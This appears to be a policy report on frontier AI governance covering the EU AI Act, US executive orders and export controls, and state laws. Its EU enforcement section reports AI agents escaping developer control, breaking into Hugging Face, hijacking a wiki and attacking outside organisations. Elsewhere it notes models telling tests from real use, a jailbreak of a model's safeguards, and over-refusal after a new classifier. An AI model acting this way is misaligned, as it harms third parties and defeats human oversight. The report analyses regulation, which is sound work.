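In November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had joined the testing statement at Bletchley. China was not a founding member.

The network's members have learned more from their joint tests about how to test models than about how dangerous the models are. The first test, in 2024, was a pilot on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. For the second, the teams put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the automated judges that marked the answers, which is a problem for any country that relies on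 them. The third, in 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Its organisers mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and did not aim to rank models.

This matters more than it may seem, because one government can hardly rely on another's results until both know that their tests measure the same thing. But the members all worked with models they could easily obtain. The exercises did not require a company to give ten governments an unreleased model, or a government to reveal what it had found in a classified test.

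In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits the US government's dislike of the word "safety" and fairly describes what the network does. AISI also works directly with some partners. It announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, covering evaluation methods and shared findings, and a joint statement with Germany in June.

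Chinese bodies have started parallel efforts. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools. Chinese and British academics have also continued to work together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a joint study by two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge, was led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) under China's World Internet Conference. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most countries had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking compliance, which suggests that setting up an institute is easier than giving it the people and access it needs.

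### Two scientific reports and their silence on policy

Testing institutes produce new evidence. Two international bodies try to establish what all the evidence amounts to.

The older report is the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit commissioned under Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries, along with organisations such as the UN and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts. The writers decide what goes in, unlike at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary line by line. The report's secretariat is connected to government through AISI, which provides some of its staff. The others come from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

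The 2026 edition concluded that capabilities were still rising, particularly in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, and that testing before release had become less reliable. Models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, and test scores were poor predictors of what happened after deployment. AISI's later results support this.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and broader. It has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel presented its first report to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The panel found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while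 reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It also estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. According to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, the report's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities.

Neither body recommends policy. The International AI Safety Report aims to give governments with very different politics a common account of the evidence, and few of them would keep nominating advisers to a project that told them to license models or leave them alone. The UN co-chairs gave a similar reason, that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. Avoiding recommendations is sensible for a new body with members from rival powers, but it is hard to square with the panel's own argument that by the time the evidence is clear it may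 be too late to act. A government that accepts this argument needs advice on what to do under uncertainty, which the panel has ruled out giving. Avoiding recommendations will also become harder, because one of the panel's next briefs is on how well governance instruments work, and it is difficult to report that one kind of rule works better than another without recommending it.

On 8 July, the day after the Geneva session ended, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. The co-chairs' refusal to make recommendations is the closest thing to an answer, but it is only a partial one, because a panel can avoid taking sides on policy and still depend on the governments that appoint it, or on companies for its data. A smaller problem is that Bengio helps to lead both reports, so agreement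 between them counts for less. The panel could address much of the criticism by publishing its members' interests, its reviewers' comments and the points on which members disagreed.

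## The European Union: binding duties for the largest models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can make a company hand over a model, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. Its authority comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

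### How a model comes under the strictest rules

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into that class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high impact capabilities once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can change that threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

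Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers usually learn this beforehand. The preamble to the Act, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing power in advance. A company that reserves chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission well before it has a finished model to test.

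When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments not well enough supported, it rejects them and the model stays in the stricter class.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold or that its developer never reported. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Designation can cover capable models that a compute threshold misses, but only if someone identifies them.

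### Four duties and no licence

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives developers of these models four duties:

- **Evaluate** the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- **Assess and mitigate** systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Report** serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".
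- **Secure** the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

A developer that believes it has complied with these duties can release its model without waiting for EU approval. The Act has nothing like the "gates" that some participants at Bletchley suggested. The information developers send to the AI Office is confidential, so outsiders may learn little from it.

The duties are also vague. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days "undue delay" allows. The EU left those details to a code of practice.

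### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

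A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework. According to the law firm Kennedys, the framework should cover models in development as well as those on the market. The company sets its own acceptable level of risk in advance, as in clause IV of the Seoul commitments, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is within that level. But a regulator can now read the framework, ask for the evidence behind it and demand changes.

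Before placing a model on the market, the company sends the AI Office a model report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The company must also protect unreleased parameters from theft, including by its own staff.

The Code is stricter on outside testing than the Seoul commitments, which left it optional. A signatory must get qualified independent evaluators to test its model unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the signatory has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, since few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks.

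The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
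| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act's own definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), does not mention cybersecurity breaches. It covers the other three rows and includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. To make companies less reluctant to report, the Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

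### Who signed, and what it gains them

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organisations that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the list.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A non-signer has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and let the Commission assess them. Meta would have to do this for any model above the threshold that it offers in the EU, and xAI has to do it for transparency and copyright. Only a harmonised European standard, not the Code, would give a developer a legal presumption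 that it complies.

Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but as a signatory of the Code it must submit one to the AI Office. The office may therefore have a framework that Mistral's customers and critics have never seen.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can request documents and information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

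In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that the Commission can also fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. Before ordering a measure, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

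### The first four months of enforcement

So far, the AI Office has used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30, most of them companies not already in informal talks with the office.

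By then, several AI agents had escaped their developers' control. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model during an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes both disclosures. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

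Two earlier incidents, both from May, became public in September. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In the other, according to independent security researchers, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt.

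OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but filed no formal report on the RubyGems one, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident either, but The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) had already quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirming receipt of an incident report. Regnier's statement is the better evidence, though he would not say when the report had arrived.

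On 11 September, Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, but it has not done so. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

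*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations for December or January. On the record, the Commission says only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. As of 6 December, it had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these rules.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in the laboratory?

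The outcome may depend on the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal and never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover tests of such models.

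The Commission could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, also took part. It could also point out that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development", which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats some internal use as covered, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service to others or when its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

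These replies are fairly strong for Sol and weaker for the unreleased model. A company can easily have a duty to foresee risks from developing a product it sells, but no duty at all for a prototype it never sells. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) similarly argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The wiki incident exposes another gap. None of the Code's deadlines clearly applies, because nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Yet thousands of agents apparently ignoring their instructions is the kind of early warning a regulator would want. The EU could close both gaps by making any loss of control reportable, even if the model is not on sale and nobody is hurt.

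### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Headlines about a delay to the Act mostly concern its high-risk rules, which are separate from the rules above and depend on what an AI system is for. A small model that screens job applicants can be high-risk, while a frontier model comes under the systemic-risk rules even if nobody uses it for hiring.

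Stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned, according to the National Law Review. The deadline for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved back 12 months to 2 August 2028. The Commission justified the delays by saying that consultations in 2025 had revealed difficulties in putting the rules into practice.

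The Omnibus left the 10²⁵ threshold and the notification procedure unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, found that they rolled back none of the provisions already in force, which include the Article 55 duties. The Omnibus extended the AI Office's role in some respects. The office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

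### Do the rules slow access and investment?

Critics of the Act argue that investors will put their money elsewhere and that companies will launch their models late in Europe, or not at all. Meta did tell Axios in July 2024 that it would keep its next Llama models, which handled images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. But that was a year before the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, and Meta's dispute with European regulators was then mainly about training on personal data, which falls under privacy law.

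A more recent interruption came from the US government, which blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Cornelißen still advises European project managers to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a risk with a low probability but serious effects for anyone who relies on agents. This assessment seems about right. The Act gives the Commission the power to cause the harm that critics fear, but a recall would hurt European users as well as the developer, so the Commission has good reason to reserve recalls for emergencies.

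The investment argument is harder to test. The Article 55 duties apply only to a small number of providers, most of them large American companies, so they don't directly burden a typical European start-up. They could still discourage a European company from trying to reach the frontier, because a compliance team would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Google's. The Commission treats the shortage of European frontier AI as a problem of capital and infrastructure. It has promised a fund to attract private money, and in July 2026 it published the views of more than 100 experts on how to make the EU more competitive (the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026)).

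The Commission is not a neutral judge of its own law, and neither side has convincing evidence. Such evidence would have to compare release dates and investment before and after August 2025, and separate the effects of these duties from those of privacy and competition law. Until someone does that work, the critics' best argument is about legal uncertainty, because a company that cannot tell whether the law covers its internal tests will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety.

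### Can the AI Office check what it receives?

The complaint about staffing has better evidence. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for the most advanced models at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave the European Parliament a slightly higher figure of more than 40 in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On either count, the first round of requests alone brought in answers from nearly as many companies as the unit has staff. The think tank Pour Demain found projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

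Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit has a technical background and that the office has help. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both in September. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The 60 experts of the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about the loss-of-control incidents. Three of them, Samwald, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped write the Code's safety chapter, so the office can consult them on its intended meaning.

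Outside experts can help interpret a model report but cannot replace permanent staff who run their own tests. The panel's members have other jobs, and ENISA's expertise does not cover biology. The Code's external evaluators could do much of the testing, but the company picks them.

The record so far is mixed. The AI Office read what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered closely enough to find it inadequate. But independent researchers made the RubyGems incident public, four months after it happened. More evaluators would not necessarily have caught it, because the evidence was on OpenAI's servers and in the registry's logs, though insiders might have. The office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. A few good tips may help an office of this size more than another hundred pages of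 model reports.

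## The United States: federal orders, state laws and export controls

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so the United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office. Presidents have instead issued executive orders, which direct federal agencies to use powers they already have and can be revoked by the next president. The binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states, chiefly California and New York. In June 2026 the federal government also used an export control law to take two Anthropic models off the market for more than two weeks.

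### Biden's reporting duties and their repeal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, imposed reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's parameters and the results of adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

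The order's other main regulation would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models. Neither regulation let officials delay a launch. The order did little more than use the government's power under the Defense Production Act to ask for information. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation ended what the law firm Linklaters describes as the order's testing and reporting requirements.

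Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed instead to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world and to remove rules that might slow the industry. It called for CAISI to assess frontier models for national security risks but did not restore any reporting requirement.

The administration changed its position because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the model's release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and this alarmed some federal officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A draft order gave the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release. Trump called off the signing because he worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive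 order* (2026) credits David Sacks, who had been advising Trump on AI, with cutting the review period to 30 days and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump signed the shorter version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to build the review process.

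The process begins with classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. Officials use the tests to set a threshold, which is also classified. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses this threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model".

A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Early access is meant to let hospitals, banks and utilities find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Because the 30 days end when the partners get access, the public launch may come well over a month after officials first see the model.

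The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal at New York University, argues that the administration had no real choice, because compulsory licensing would have needed a statute, the order cites none, and the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt to impose it without one.

A capability test can identify a model that is good at hacking but would have fallen below Biden's compute threshold, and keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train models to do well or badly on it. But a company cannot run the NSA's test itself, so it has to ask officials whether its model meets the threshold. The test also covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold, even though governments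 at Seoul two years earlier had named biological weapons as a severe risk.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, a week after the order. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

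The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, stress-tested Fable and found a way past some of its safeguards, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in Fortune. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

On Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, with financial and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

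Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

#### What each side said

In *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official told Axios that the jailbreak had raised national security fears and that officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Relations were already bad, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese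 Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same flaws when the company tested them. It adds that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

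If those tests are right, the controls denied attackers very little. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but the government has not published evidence against it, and the company says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The need to strengthen government systems is a better reason for the letter, because it does not depend on this jailbreak being serious. Officials had a day or so to judge an alarming report about a model that was already on sale, and a short pause is easier to undo than a successful attack on a power grid. Still, such a narrow jailbreak is a poor reason to shut down a model. AISI's experts have found far broader ones in every system they have tested, so a government that applied the same standard to everyone would have to withdraw every frontier model.

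Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable now refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for government research and quick warning of serious jailbreaks.

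Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The draft scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale might have helped in June, when the two sides disagreed over whether they were looking at a threat to national security or routine debugging, but companies that sell the models should not set it alone.

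#### Was it an export?

The letter rested on a new legal theory, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. These controls normally apply when a product or technical information crosses a border. They also cover a "deemed export", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. A cloud model fits these rules awkwardly, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, because its parameters stay on American servers and the foreign user receives only the answers to questions. Commerce therefore had to treat access to a capability as possession of the technology.

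A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review also argues that the law fits poorly. Commerce had previously held that potential access to information does not count as releasing it, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. Commerce might instead have listed the models as controlled items, but the entry that would have covered model parameters came from a Biden rule on the spread of AI, which Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded in May 2025. Because Anthropic complied, the episode left the question unsettled, and the next company to receive a letter will have to decide whether to obey or test the theory in court.

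#### The damage among allies

Lutnick's letter applied the same rules to a bank in London as to a laboratory in Beijing. Britain got no exemption, although AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, argued that the cutoff had undermined the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) compares the cutoff to the Snowden leaks of 2013, after which foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology and the distrust lasted for years. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

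Some of this demand for independence already existed. Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 projects to build their own AI, and says that foreign diplomats had complained before June that Glasswing was initially open only to Americans. A hospital or ministry that had built Fable into its work lost it on a Friday night with no notice. That gave European governments a concrete example of a previously theoretical risk, though an 18-day interruption will not by itself give Europe a frontier developer.

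### How the voluntary scheme has worked since August

Before the review framework was ready, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch but instead began on 26 June with a preview for partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The limits ended on 8 July. Later that month, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which companies got early access to the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

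The administration completed the framework at the start of August and briefed selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. That could be wider than the cyber test in the order, but outsiders cannot tell. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses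 it. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because a test of an early version may be a poor guide to the one people will use.

The government reviewed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability, before its launch on 3 September. Altman stressed to Axios that the process was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. It had also chosen to slow the release to add safety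 tests, so it is hard to say how much difference the government's review made.

#### Open models and small developers

The framework leaves out open-weight models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. This is partly realistic, since a voluntary American scheme was never going to reach Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, as the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But it limits what a review can achieve. If the best open-weight models are about half a year behind in cyber capability, defenders have roughly that long to use a reviewed model before anyone can download something similar. The value of reviewing closed models before release depends on whether hospitals and utilities patch their systems in that time.

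Secrecy also harms competition. A coalition from the left and right has called for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. A smaller developer cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to AISI, which depends on early access to American models.

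#### Voluntary in name only?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had already argued this in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic are a standing threat to any company that refuses a request, so the government in effect decides who may release what and when. He argues that nothing stops it from rewarding friends. For example, it could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic one. The White House disputes the premise. When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, an official told Axios that the government had not given OpenAI clearance, because none was necessary (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

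The White House is right about the law, but Conner is closer to the truth about what happens in practice, though he may overstate how much the threat explains. A source told Axios that OpenAI was working with officials on the GPT-5.6 release before the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI also has its own reasons to want a good relationship with Washington. But a company deciding whether to refuse a review has to consider that the last one to turn down a request to pause lost its newest models within a day or so. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, which makes it even harder to separate safety decisions from punishment.

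A licensing system set out in law would at least have published criteria, deadlines and appeals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June shutdown the worst version of licensing because it lacked them. Anthropic believes "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. This remedy is probably a good one, since both the company subject to the shutdown and one of the administration's sharpest critics propose much the same thing.

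### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York both require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and they use the same thresholds to decide who is covered. Neither state licenses models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since the start of 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect at the start of 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely.

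| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
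| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk and how they protect their models' parameters. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

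With each new frontier model, the developer also publishes a report summarising its risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. It sends the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, which the Seoul commitments did not specifically address. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 also gives company promises some legal weight. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework or for making a materially misleading statement about its models' catastrophic risks. If xAI had dropped its capability thresholds under this law, it would have had to publish and explain the change within 30 days. It could still have dropped them, because the state does not decide how strict a framework has to be.

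The penalties are small for companies of this size. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so a $1 million fine would be about a millionth of its value. Bad publicity and the chance that a false statement will come up in a later lawsuit are probably better deterrents. The definition of an incident is also narrow. California counts loss of control over a model as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so whether a similar one would be reportable could depend on what the agents had hidden from OpenAI.

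### The fight over pre-emption

Overriding state AI laws with federal law, known as pre-emption, would take an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress had authorised. The president cannot do it by order alone. An attempt in Congress failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

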